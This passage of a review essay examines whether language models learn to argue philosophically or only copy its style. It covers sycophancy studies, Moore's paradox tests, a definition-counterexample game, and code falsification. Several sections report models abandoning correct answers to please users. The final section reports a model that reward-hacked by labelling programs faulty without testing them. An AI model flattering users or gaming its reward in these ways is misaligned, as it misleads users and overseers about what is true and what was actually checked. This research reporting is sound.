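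*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem with a simpler method, which compares two examples' gradients, the directions in which they would push a model's weights during training. Kim and colleagues rewrote questions from five tests in seven answer formats. Examples from different tests had a gradient similarity of about 0.4 (1 is a perfect match) if they shared a format, but examples from the same test had a similarity of about zero if they were in different kinds of format.

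If the same were true of influence functions, Ruis and colleagues might have been measuring layout, which is what we would expect if models learn only style. They found that formatting explained some of the similarity between questions, but most of the pattern disappeared for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions and required no reasoning. Some of the top documents were also JavaScript, which looks nothing like a worked answer in English. Kim and colleagues note that they studied examples from later training, and that the influence of pretraining documents is a separate question. So the evidence for learned procedures is weaker than it first appeared, but format alone probably doesn't explain it.

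### Good habits and wrong answers

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) begins by comparing two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that learned to play Countdown, a game in which players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Although the models started at a similar low level and received the same reinforcement learning, Qwen ended up solving about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

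Gandhi and colleagues noticed that before this training, Qwen already checked its results and gave up on approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. So they trained Llama on examples of such habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well even when all the examples reached wrong answers, but stayed at 30 to 35% when they contained only filler of the same length.

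Both sides can use this result. Worked examples with wrong answers still look like careful reasoning, so a skeptic can say that Llama copied a style. The copied habits also became useful through a second stage of training in which a program checked the answers, and no such program exists for most philosophical questions.

But filler didn't work, so the style must have been doing something. What a model has already written affects what it writes next. Once it has written that 280 is too high, it is likely to try something different. Similarly, writing "one might object" makes an objection more likely to follow. The objection may be bad, but without the phrase the model might not have produced one. Some of philosophy's stock phrases could therefore help a model learn to argue, particularly if something later rewards it for objections that work.

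Gandhi and colleagues also showed that Llama could learn the habits from pretraining. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the habits, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this version also matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of mathematical text without the habits improved much less. The habits were uncommon even in web text about mathematics. Philosophical prose may contain more of them, because philosophers often raise objections to their own claims, but published papers rarely include abandoned attempts.

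In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how far such training carries over to new material. They built an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations and showed a very small model every fact on its own, but used only some of the facts in chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on chains that involved the other facts. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. If larger models learn similarly, a model could use coins in a counterexample without having read an epistemology paper about coins. Huang and colleagues also cite research from earlier in 2026 in which reasoning examples in pretraining had benefits that later training could not fully replace.

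Other results are less encouraging. *ArgGYM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on defeasible arguments, in which a conclusion stands unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. A program can check these arguments because their rules are explicit. The model's success rate on complete tasks more than doubled, and some of the improvement carried over to tests in ordinary English that also state their rules and exceptions. But on the Belief-R test, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence called for it, before or after training. Practice with formal refutations did not teach the model to concede refuted claims, which is a basic norm of argument.

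None of these experiments trained a model on philosophical prose alone. They used generated syllogisms, debates, arithmetic and puzzles, and most of the models had already been trained on a wide variety of text. The results make it more plausible that a model could learn to argue from philosophical prose, but they don't show that any model has.

Researchers could test this by adapting the method that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar. They could remove philosophical counterexamples from the training text, train a new model, and see whether it could still produce them. The model might well succeed. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models that had never seen phrases like "a beautiful five days" learned the construction anyway, from related ones. A model might similarly learn from mathematics and internet arguments how to give philosophical counterexamples.

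### Philosophy as a by-product

If so, the lack of experiments on philosophical prose matters less, because philosophical skill might come from becoming more capable in general. Forethought's guest essay, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, supports this with an analogy to human evolution. Evolution selected for a general ability to reason, and philosophical ability came with it, even though answering philosophical puzzles well did not help our ancestors have more children. Training might do the same for AI, and developers are at least trying to make models that think clearly, while evolution had no such goal.

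The analogy shows that philosophical skill can arise without direct selection for it, but not that this is likely, because humans are the only example. People were about as intelligent as we are for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a Socratic dialogue. Philosophy as we know it also required writing, teaching and generations of criticism. Models may have an advantage here, since much of that criticism is in their training text.

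The essay itself raises the objection that careful reasoning might only make someone's beliefs more coherent, and a person who starts from the wrong assumptions can be coherent and mistaken. That is a serious problem for an AI meant to discover the truth about morality. It matters less for the ability to argue, because much of arguing is showing people that their claims are inconsistent. A model with odd assumptions could still find the contradiction in someone else's position.

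If the argument is right, models that are better in general should also be better at philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranked models by how well they judged philosophical arguments, and the ranking mostly fit this pattern. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, for example, and Claude Opus did better than the smaller Claude Sonnet. But newer models have usually had more training of every kind, including on human ratings, so the ranking can't show that general ability was the cause.

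In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2026) found less transfer in scientific argument. They gave models sentences from authors' replies to peer reviewers and asked whether each sentence agreed with the reviewer, disputed the point or did neither. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model from 2025, was right 49.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 32.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. After special training, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters did better than o3. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that models need explicit training to argue about science.

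That test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The small model was trained on labelled examples, so it could learn where the dataset's creators drew the line between agreement and mere politeness, while the other models had to guess. o3 was right 86% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or refuted a scientific claim.

### If philosophy is a science

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much more like other sciences than most people believe. In his view, philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science, and its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. He also thinks it advances through small contributions by thousands of people rather than through a few visionaries. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April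 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out what this view would mean for AI.

If that is right, an AI that can use the methods of the other sciences should be able to use those of philosophy. Many copies of it could also work on small problems at once. Philosophy would remain out of reach only if it were exceptional in the way Williamson denies. Even so, the post concludes that Wei Dai, who expects AI to have special trouble with philosophy, is more likely to be right.

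Dai replied to the post by challenging Williamson's supporters to explain why, if philosophy is just another science, it lags so far behind mathematics and the other sciences. Mathematics has logic and set theory, which define fairly precisely what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for predicting data that favors simpler explanations. These are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Dai thinks this is because we understand mathematics and science much better than philosophy, and that the same understanding helps us improve AI in those fields.

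They could answer that scientists did plenty of good science before anyone formalized it. But the challenge still matters for training, because even when two fields share methods, a model may be able to practise them with reliable feedback in only one.

The guest essay on Forethought describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman to get around this. Developers would build AIs with different approaches to reasoning, find out which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, and then use it for philosophy. The plan depends on something close to Williamson's view, because the best way to reason about checkable questions might not be the best way to reason about the rest.

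Williamson's view is also more about how philosophers should work than about what they have written so far. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk about his methodology, lists his recommendations that philosophers prefer precision to profundity, build formal models whose predictions they can test, and accept constraints from other disciplines. He first made his case in a 2006 paper, "Must Do Better", whose title suggests that he did not think his colleagues were already doing all this. A model that learned to predict their papers would learn their actual habits, good and bad.

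The comparison with other sciences is more convincing for single argumentative moves than for philosophy as a whole. Mathematicians use reductio constantly and refute conjectures with counterexamples. A model that has learned to use counterexamples in mathematics has learned much of the structure of Gettier's argument, including the need for a case that meets every condition in the definition. In mathematics, though, the definitions settle whether an example counts. Gettier also relied on the judgement that Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and no theorem establishes that. A model would have to learn it from the way people use the word "know", and its training text contains a vast number of examples, most of them outside philosophy.

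## The case that models have the ability but do not reliably use it

A model might be able to argue well and still argue badly in most conversations. It might pick the better of two arguments when asked to grade them, then abandon that argument as soon as a user objects. On this view, a model learns the skill by predicting text, and post-training determines whether it uses that skill in ordinary conversations.

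### Capability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, distinguishes what an AI can do (its capability) from what it will do (its disposition). Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, is mainly concerned with future AIs much more capable than people, which will have to apply human concepts to cases people have never considered. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, for example, but emotional rhetoric is a less clear case, and a very capable AI will have ways of influencing people that nobody has judged yet. Philosophers face the same kind of question when they test a definition of knowledge on Gettier's examples. Carlsmith wants AIs to answer such questions in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

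Carlsmith expects the capability for philosophy to come eventually, by default. An AI that is better than people at everything is also better at philosophy, and could work out how people would extend the concept of manipulation, though it might not care. This argument about capability is true almost by definition, so we can't infer from it whether current models have the ability or when later ones will. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter, and that getting the ability early might take specialized training data.

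The disposition is harder to produce, because developers can't easily tell when to reward it. Other subjects that are hard to check have easier cases to train on. For example, developers can't yet grade forecasts about the distant future, but they can grade forecasts about next month and hope that good habits carry over. Philosophy, and especially ethics, has no such results to grade against. Philosophers sometimes reach a consensus, but it might be wrong. Carlsmith thinks some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer. Training a model to handle those would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

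Developers could still reward good single moves in an argument, since these are easier to judge than philosophy as a whole. But a rater who likes agreement might also reward a model for giving up a sound argument.

### What philosophers disliked

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments at American doctoral universities. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how the philosophers develop ideas and whether models could help. Those with little experience of models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Ye and colleagues then looked for common themes in the recordings and transcripts.

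None of the philosophers thought that models could reliably help with the most demanding parts of their work. They found models too neutral and detached ("bland" and "cowardly"), as well as servile and incurious. Models answered questions but didn't ask any, which made them less useful to someone still working out what the problem was. Some philosophers could easily talk a model into contradicting itself. When they pointed out a mistake, the model would apologize and offer a correction that sounded convincing but missed the point.

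Most of these complaints are about disposition, since a model could be bland and incurious and still be able to argue. But the philosophers couldn't always tell from a conversation whether a problem was one of disposition or ability. A model that doesn't address an objection may tend to avoid conflict, or it may be unable to answer.

The interviews describe GPT-4-generation models, and some of the habits have since changed. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that newer models seldom apologized when users challenged them, but distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to match what the user had said. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

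### Yielding to good and bad objections

A reasonable arguer should keep a position when the objection to it is bad and give it up when the objection is good. To test whether models do this, Kim and Khashabi had eight of them answer multiple-choice questions on subjects from logic to medicine. They paired each correct answer with another model's argument for a wrong one, and each wrong answer with another model's argument for the correct one.

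Each model met the objection in several ways. It might come from a user, or the model might see it side by side with its own answer and have to pick the more accurate of the two. The table gives the average percentage of objections that the eight models accepted:

| How the model met the objection | Bad objections | Good objections |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 31 | 56 |
| Full argument from a user | 45 | 66 |
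| Answer only, in formal wording | 16 | 32 |
| "The answer should be C" (or another letter) | 76 | 93 |

All the models except GPT-4o mini accepted a full argument more often when it came from a user than when they judged it side by side. As a judge, GPT-4.1 accepted 13.4% of bad objections and 39.7% of good ones. When the objections came from a user, it accepted 23.5% and 49.0%. Both rates rose by about ten points, and the model distinguished good objections from bad about as well as before, as we would expect if the problem is disposition. Llama-3.3-70B fits less well, because in conversation its acceptance of bad objections rose from 43.4% to 80.3%, while its acceptance of good ones rose only from 69.7% to 91.6%.

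The side-by-side results also show a limit on ability, because the models accepted nearly a third of the bad objections and rejected almost half of the good ones. The questions were harder than average, though, because Kim and Khashabi only used those on which models disagreed. The success of "The answer should be C" is harder to interpret, because the models may have taken it as an instruction.

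*Who Flips?* (2026) tried to remove the social pressure altogether. Seven leading models answered questions and then read a coherent argument for a wrong option, with no user insisting on it. They abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Politeness can't explain this, although a habit of trusting whatever is in the prompt might. It is hard to believe that the models that abandoned the most answers could recognize the bad arguments and were only failing to use that ability.

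Some models do better when they can write longer replies. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) responded to small models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how long their next reply could be. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, those figures rose to 43.2% and 13.6%.

Lee uses a simple formula to work out whether a challenge helps overall. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

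(1 − a)c − ak

With the longer replies, Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With the short replies, the challenge lowered its accuracy slightly. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers, so judging it by its phrasing would greatly overestimate how often it gave in.

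Newer and larger models differ from one another just as much. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user pushed back. On short moral stories, GPT-5 mini was 38 points more likely to change its verdict if the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more likely if the user mildly questioned the answer without giving a verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed more by the mild question than by the opposite opinion. Neither affected Claude Opus 5's verdicts. The philosophers' complaint that models change their minds too easily is therefore out of date for at least one model, though it is hard to tell good judgement from stubbornness on moral stories without an agreed answer.

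Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or just giving in to the user. Of the two models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like a good arguer. When the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, and usually recalculated first. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly without showing any new work.

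### What post-training changes

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models at each stage of training. When challenged, the base models already abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The finished models abandoned 43% to 68%, each a smaller share than its base model. The base models may have been predicting that a person in the conversation would back down, rather than trying to please anyone.

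Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend on questions of opinion. In these tests, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a topic in philosophy, politics or language research. The base models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, and the finished models 92% to 94%. In two of the three models, most of the increase came from training on examples of good responses, before any training on preferences.

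So post-training made these models firmer on questions with a right answer and more agreeable on questions without one. That fits Carlsmith's concern about subjects that developers can't check, though the two tests differ in other ways.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine older models, such as GPT-4o, factual and moral questions, and told them that experts or most people favored a particular answer. On factual questions, the models followed 40% of the helpful hints and 32% of the misleading ones. On moral questions, they followed 37% of each. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. But the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the answer key only 50% of the time, the same as guessing between two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, hints towards and away from it should work about equally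 well. The equal rates on moral questions may therefore reflect the questions more than the models' moral judgement.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides the best evidence that post-training determines when a model yields to users. Huang and Cai tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. Most of the models already yielded before post-training, which then raised or lowered how often they yielded overall. But in models whose post-training began with example responses, post-training mostly determined which questions they yielded on.

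In one of Huang and Cai's stories, someone bakes peanut cookies for a friend because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. Huang and Cai wrote a first verdict for the assistant, then had the user state the opposite opinion. The user's opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of abandoning that verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same Llama base model, the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. The two models had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards.

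The evidence that models learn the skill in pretraining is less direct. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the internal features of a small Qwen base model with those of versions trained further. Reinforcement learning introduced few new features, which suggests that it mostly uses features the model learned in pretraining. But a model could also gain a new skill by combining old features in a new way.

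### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing, but nobody could sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that asserting something implies you believe it, so the second half of the sentence denies what asserting the first half implies. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 understand this connection.

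In the test sentences, a speaker called Robin talked about everyday matters, such as whether a side gate is closed. Overall, the models rated the paradoxical sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. Changing the situation made the paradoxical sentences more acceptable, but changing the wording generally didn't. Models that reasoned before answering accepted the paradoxical sentence 53 points more often when Robin was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. These models had therefore learned more than that sentences of this form are odd.

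Zheng and colleagues then checked whether each model's judgements were consistent with one another. First they described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each. Then they gave the model one of Robin's sentences and asked how likely each situation was. These judgements should be related by

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the paradoxical sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, and anyone who hears her say it should rule that situation out. The models often failed to do so. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Many models judged that she would say the gate isn't closed rather than the paradoxical sentence. Yet when told that she had said the paradoxical sentence, they still treated this situation as a possible explanation.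 With reasoning turned on, models failed to rule out 27% to 58% of the situations they should have, depending on the model family. They made fewer such errors with reasoning turned off.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence appeared without context, the models rejected it in 70% of samples by naming Moore's paradox or stating the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

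That conclusion may be too strong. Zheng and colleagues compared the models with an idealized listener, and people might not match it either. Applying a known rule can also show competence, as when a philosopher follows Zagzebski's recipe for refuting definitions of knowledge. By Zheng and colleagues' standard, the rule did sometimes lead models to the wrong answer. They count the sentence as acceptable when Robin has good evidence for something she can't bring herself to believe, but Claude Haiku still rejected it about half the time. However, that standard assumes that assertion requires justification but not belief, which philosophers dispute.

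The experiment also concerns only what Robin says. A model could correctly treat assertion as implying belief and still assert whatever a user wants to hear. A more direct test would compare a model's answer under pressure with its answer to the same question in a new conversation.

### Abilities that need a prompt

Someone can speak Portuguese and go for years without doing so, and we would usually still say they have the ability. A skeptic could object that a model lacks any ability it shows only with special prompting, but that depends on whether the prompt supplies the skill or only an occasion to use it. Asking GPT-4.1 to compare two answers doesn't tell it which one is right, and neither does allowing Qwen3-4B a longer reply. If a model does better under those conditions, it already had the ability. Examples in the prompt are harder to interpret, because a few graded critiques can improve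 a model's judgement of other critiques but may also teach it what the graders like.

A prompt can change how often a model follows hints without improving its judgement about them. When Kim and Flanigan asked models to reason first, the models followed more of both the helpful and the misleading hints. When told to ignore what others thought, the models followed fewer of both. The second prompt would have looked like a success if the experiment had measured only resistance to misleading hints.

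Tuning can have the same effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how four small models responded to unsupported pressure and to real evidence. Before any tuning, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when shown a note with relevant evidence. Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B became 33 points less likely to give in, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown evidence. Krabbe would count this stubbornness as a failure too. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped, but didn't fully solve the problem.

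Successful tuning may teach a model the ability rather than reveal one it already had. The case for a hidden ability is stronger if a small amount of training produces the improvement, if the improvement carries over to new subjects, and if training on material with the same style but no useful content doesn't produce it. Even then, researchers would need to have started with a base model to show whether the ability came from pretraining.

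A model's failure is also inconclusive, since another prompt might have worked. But people who believe in a hidden ability need to specify in advance which prompts would reveal it, or no result could count against their claim. The prompts also have to work for someone who doesn't already know the answer. Telling a model to stand firm is useful if its argument is sound, but a user who is unsure about the argument can't know when to say it.

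## Finding counterexamples

A model can resist a user's bad objection without coming up with anything new. To refute a definition, it has to invent a case, check it against every condition in the definition, and judge whether the concept applies. Philosophy graduate students sometimes make a game of this. One proposes a definition, another finds a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition. Drucker and Mahowald had language models play this game for thousands of rounds.

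### How the models played

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model described a concrete, realistic case that the definition would get wrong. Another copy revised the definition to deal with the case, and the process repeated with the revised definition. The instructions prohibited repairing a definition by switching to a different concept, making it trivial or merely listing exceptions.

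In one version of the game, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles in six chains of ten rounds per concept, or 1,200 rounds in all. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in six chains of 50 rounds per concept, or 6,000 rounds in all. In half of the chains the models saw all the earlier rounds, and in the other half they saw only the current definition.

Opus 4.5 also judged all 1,200 of its own counterexamples and 1,800 from the mixed chains. A valid counterexample showed that the definition was either too broad, because it included something that isn't an instance of the concept, or too narrow, because it excluded something that is. A counterexample was invalid if the definition already classified the case correctly, or if the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant.

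Early counterexamples succeeded more often than later ones. The judge accepted 69% of Opus's counterexamples to Drucker's starting definitions, 42% to 50% in the next two rounds, and only 17% to 30% in the last five. In the mixed chains, the share fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the last. Seeing the history of the chain didn't help Opus, whose overall rate was 35% with the history and 36% without it.

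### How far people agreed with the judge

Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy each rated the same 60 of Opus's counterexamples, mostly from early rounds, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60% of them. Of the 300 human judgements, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those cases Opus had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

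Opus accepted 36 of the 60 counterexamples. The five people judged those 36 a total of 180 times and accepted them 84 times (47%). When Opus rejected a counterexample, people agreed 90% of the time. So Opus's rejections were fairly reliable, and much more so than its approvals.

The plain percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the cases. Drucker and Mahowald therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

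κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted cases at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, the human raters agreed with Opus in 192 of 300 judgements, or 64%. Two raters who accepted 32% and 60% of cases at random would agree about 46% of the time (0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.40). Kappa is then (0.64 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.33.

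Kappa was 0.42 between Opus and the majority verdict of the five human raters. It was low between pairs of raters, ranging from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus therefore agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

This doesn't make Opus as good a judge as the people were. When it disagreed with them, it was more lenient eight times as often as it was stricter, whereas we would expect ordinary differences of opinion to go each way about equally often. This leniency may not show up in kappa, because a judge who accepts far too many cases may still rank the good ones above the bad ones. Because agreement among people was low, nobody can grade these counterexamples very precisely, so a small difference between two models on this test would mean little.

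### Poker, neighbors and make-believe

The starting definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus gave the clear counterexample of a professional poker player, who may be stressed and not enjoying himself but is still playing a game. All five people accepted it, as did Opus when acting as the judge.

A definition of "neighbor" required people to live in close proximity. The attacker described a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away and said this was not close. Everyone, including Opus, rejected the objection. What counts as close depends on the surroundings, and in the countryside two miles may well be close. Like the objection about poker, this one has a realistic situation and a confident verdict, but the definition already covers the case.

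The raters split over a counterexample to a later definition of a game. It described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five raters said that this isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible to call it one. Opus accepted the counterexample on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage all treat make-believe as a game. Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choice, so it is a strange authority to cite on make-believe. Ordinary usage is a better reason, since people do talk about "games of make-believe", but four of the raters, who are competent speakers themselves, disagreed.

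The people disagreed among themselves about some cases. One definition was that to accuse someone is to say they did something wrong, and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted it, and one thought the definition handled it correctly. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong. The mother never says that leaving the milk out is wrong, so if her remark is an accusation, it is a counterexample only to the second reading.

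Opus and the people also explained their verdicts differently. Opus nearly always quoted clauses of the definition and proposed refinements. It wrote, for example, that an analysis "fails to capture the epistemic conditions necessary for genuine consent". The people wrote things like "classic!" and "seems totally fine", or said they weren't sure. Anyone who graded the explanations by how philosophical they sounded would have preferred Opus, even though it accepted more bad counterexamples than the people did.

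### Longer definitions

The repairs went wrong too. Over 50 rounds in the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated each definition from 1 to 5 for accuracy and conciseness. Accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The definitions turned into lists of special cases, although the instructions had warned against this.

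A good repair corrects the underlying mistake that the counterexample exposed. The poker player shows that people can play a game without enjoying it. Adding "or done for money by professionals" to the definition would cover that case, but not a child whose parents make her play chess. The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition covers the poker player without mentioning money, and it is shorter than the patched version. It has its own problems, and the reluctant chess player may be one of them, but it at least offers an explanation of what games have in common.

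The models patched the definitions instead partly because many of the objections were bad. By the judge's count, only about a fifth of the counterexamples in the mixed chains were valid, so most repairs responded to a problem that didn't exist. A model told to fix the definition of "neighbor" after the rural case might add a clause about the countryside, which makes the definition longer but no more accurate. In Lakatos's terms, the repairing model was told to revise the definition when it often should have denied that the case was a genuine counterexample. The models might have done better if they had been allowed to reject objections.

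Drucker and Mahowald also suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. This is a known bias in models that grade text, and correcting for it might improve their play.

The definitions also lost conditions, and sometimes regained them. Drucker and Mahowald used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the ideas in each definition and tracked them through Opus's chains. The requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. By contrast, nearly every chain settled on the idea that forgiving someone means letting go of resentment. A philosopher who dropped a condition, restored it and dropped it again would owe readers an explanation, since at least one of those changes must have been a mistake.

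### What each view makes of the game

The later rounds, in which most of the attacks only looked like counterexamples, give some support to the view that models learn only the style of philosophy. But the early rounds are hard to explain this way. All five human raters accepted the poker case, which would have failed if Opus had chosen a player who was enjoying himself.

Opus might have remembered some of its cases, particularly about games, which philosophers have discussed at length since Wittgenstein argued that nothing is common to all of them. Memory is a less likely explanation for "neighbor" and "weed", which philosophers have discussed much less. These were among the easiest concepts to attack, with 55% and 48% of Opus's counterexamples judged valid. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that philosophers have written so much about lying, consent and knowledge that models may be able to define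 them fairly well just from having read it.

Even if models have learned to argue, later attacks should fail more often, because better definitions have fewer counterexamples and a perfect one has none. This explains some of the early decline in the success rate. It explains the later decline less well, because the judge's accuracy ratings stopped improving after about two rounds and the success rate kept falling long after that. The definitions may have become harder to attack because they got longer. Each added exception blocks a possible counterexample, and it is hard to find a clear gap in 95 words of qualifications.

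The third view, that models have the ability but don't reliably use it, gets some support from how Opus judged its own work. In the last five rounds of its chains, Opus rejected 70% to 83% of the counterexamples it had written. It could often recognize a bad counterexample when asked to assess it, even though it had produced that counterexample when asked for one. This may be because the instructions requested a counterexample in every round, whether or not a good one existed. Researchers could test this explanation by letting the attacking model pass and checking whether the objections it still made were better.

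That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus was also too lenient as a judge, when it was free to reject any counterexample. People rejected more than half of the counterexamples it accepted. The results fit a model that can find clear counterexamples to simple definitions and reject many of the worst ones, but has trouble with cases in between.

No people played the game in the study, so we don't know whether philosophers would do better over 50 quick rounds. Drucker and Mahowald point to the literature on causation as an example of long-term improvement, but that took many people and many years. People rated only 60 counterexamples, all from Opus's own chains, so the decline to 9% in the mixed chains depends entirely on the model judge. The judge was too lenient on the set that people checked, so the true figure may be lower. Opus 4.5 was the strongest model in the study, but developers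 have since released considerably better ones, and nobody has reported how they play.

### Counterexamples that a program can check

A clearer picture of progress comes from programming, where a computer can settle whether a counterexample works. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, described the task in a way that also fits philosophy. A claim states that every case x meeting certain conditions H also has some property P:

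H(x) ⟹ P(x)

A counterexample to the claim that P(x) is true whenever H(x) is true is a case x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. In one test, the claim was that a particular program solves a problem from a programming competition. H(x) meant that the input x obeyed the problem's rules, and P(x) meant that the program gave the right output for x. One script checked that the model's input was legal, and another compared the faulty program's output with that of a correct program.

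Sinha and colleagues collected 324 faulty programs from Codeforces, a competition site, and tested whether models could find inputs that made them fail. They removed programs that random inputs could easily break, so a model had to understand the error. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, though it could solve an estimated 48% of the same problems from scratch, based on its competition rating. Giving it a correct program to compare with the faulty one raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%. On programs that had passed all the official tests before a human competitor broke them, the two best models succeeded about 4% of the time.

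In early 2025, models were much better at solving these problems than at showing what was wrong with someone else's solution. This gap may support the style-only view, since writing a standard solution relies more on familiar patterns than finding an unfamiliar mistake does. It may also exist simply because finding the mistake is hard. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *CodeHacker* that breaking a program is often no easier than solving the original problem.

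Models have since largely overcome this weakness. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 1,046 faulty programs that had each passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke it. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of them with a single attempt at each, without running code. The two collections come from different sites, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 4% to 67%.

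Deng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, based on Qwen3.6, to decide whether a program was correct and to supply a counterexample if it wasn't. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for the right verdict. Since 85% of the programs in training were faulty, the model could do well by calling programs faulty without testing them. Its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. Its reward kept rising, but its verdicts on a separate set of programs stayed 56% to 58% accurate.

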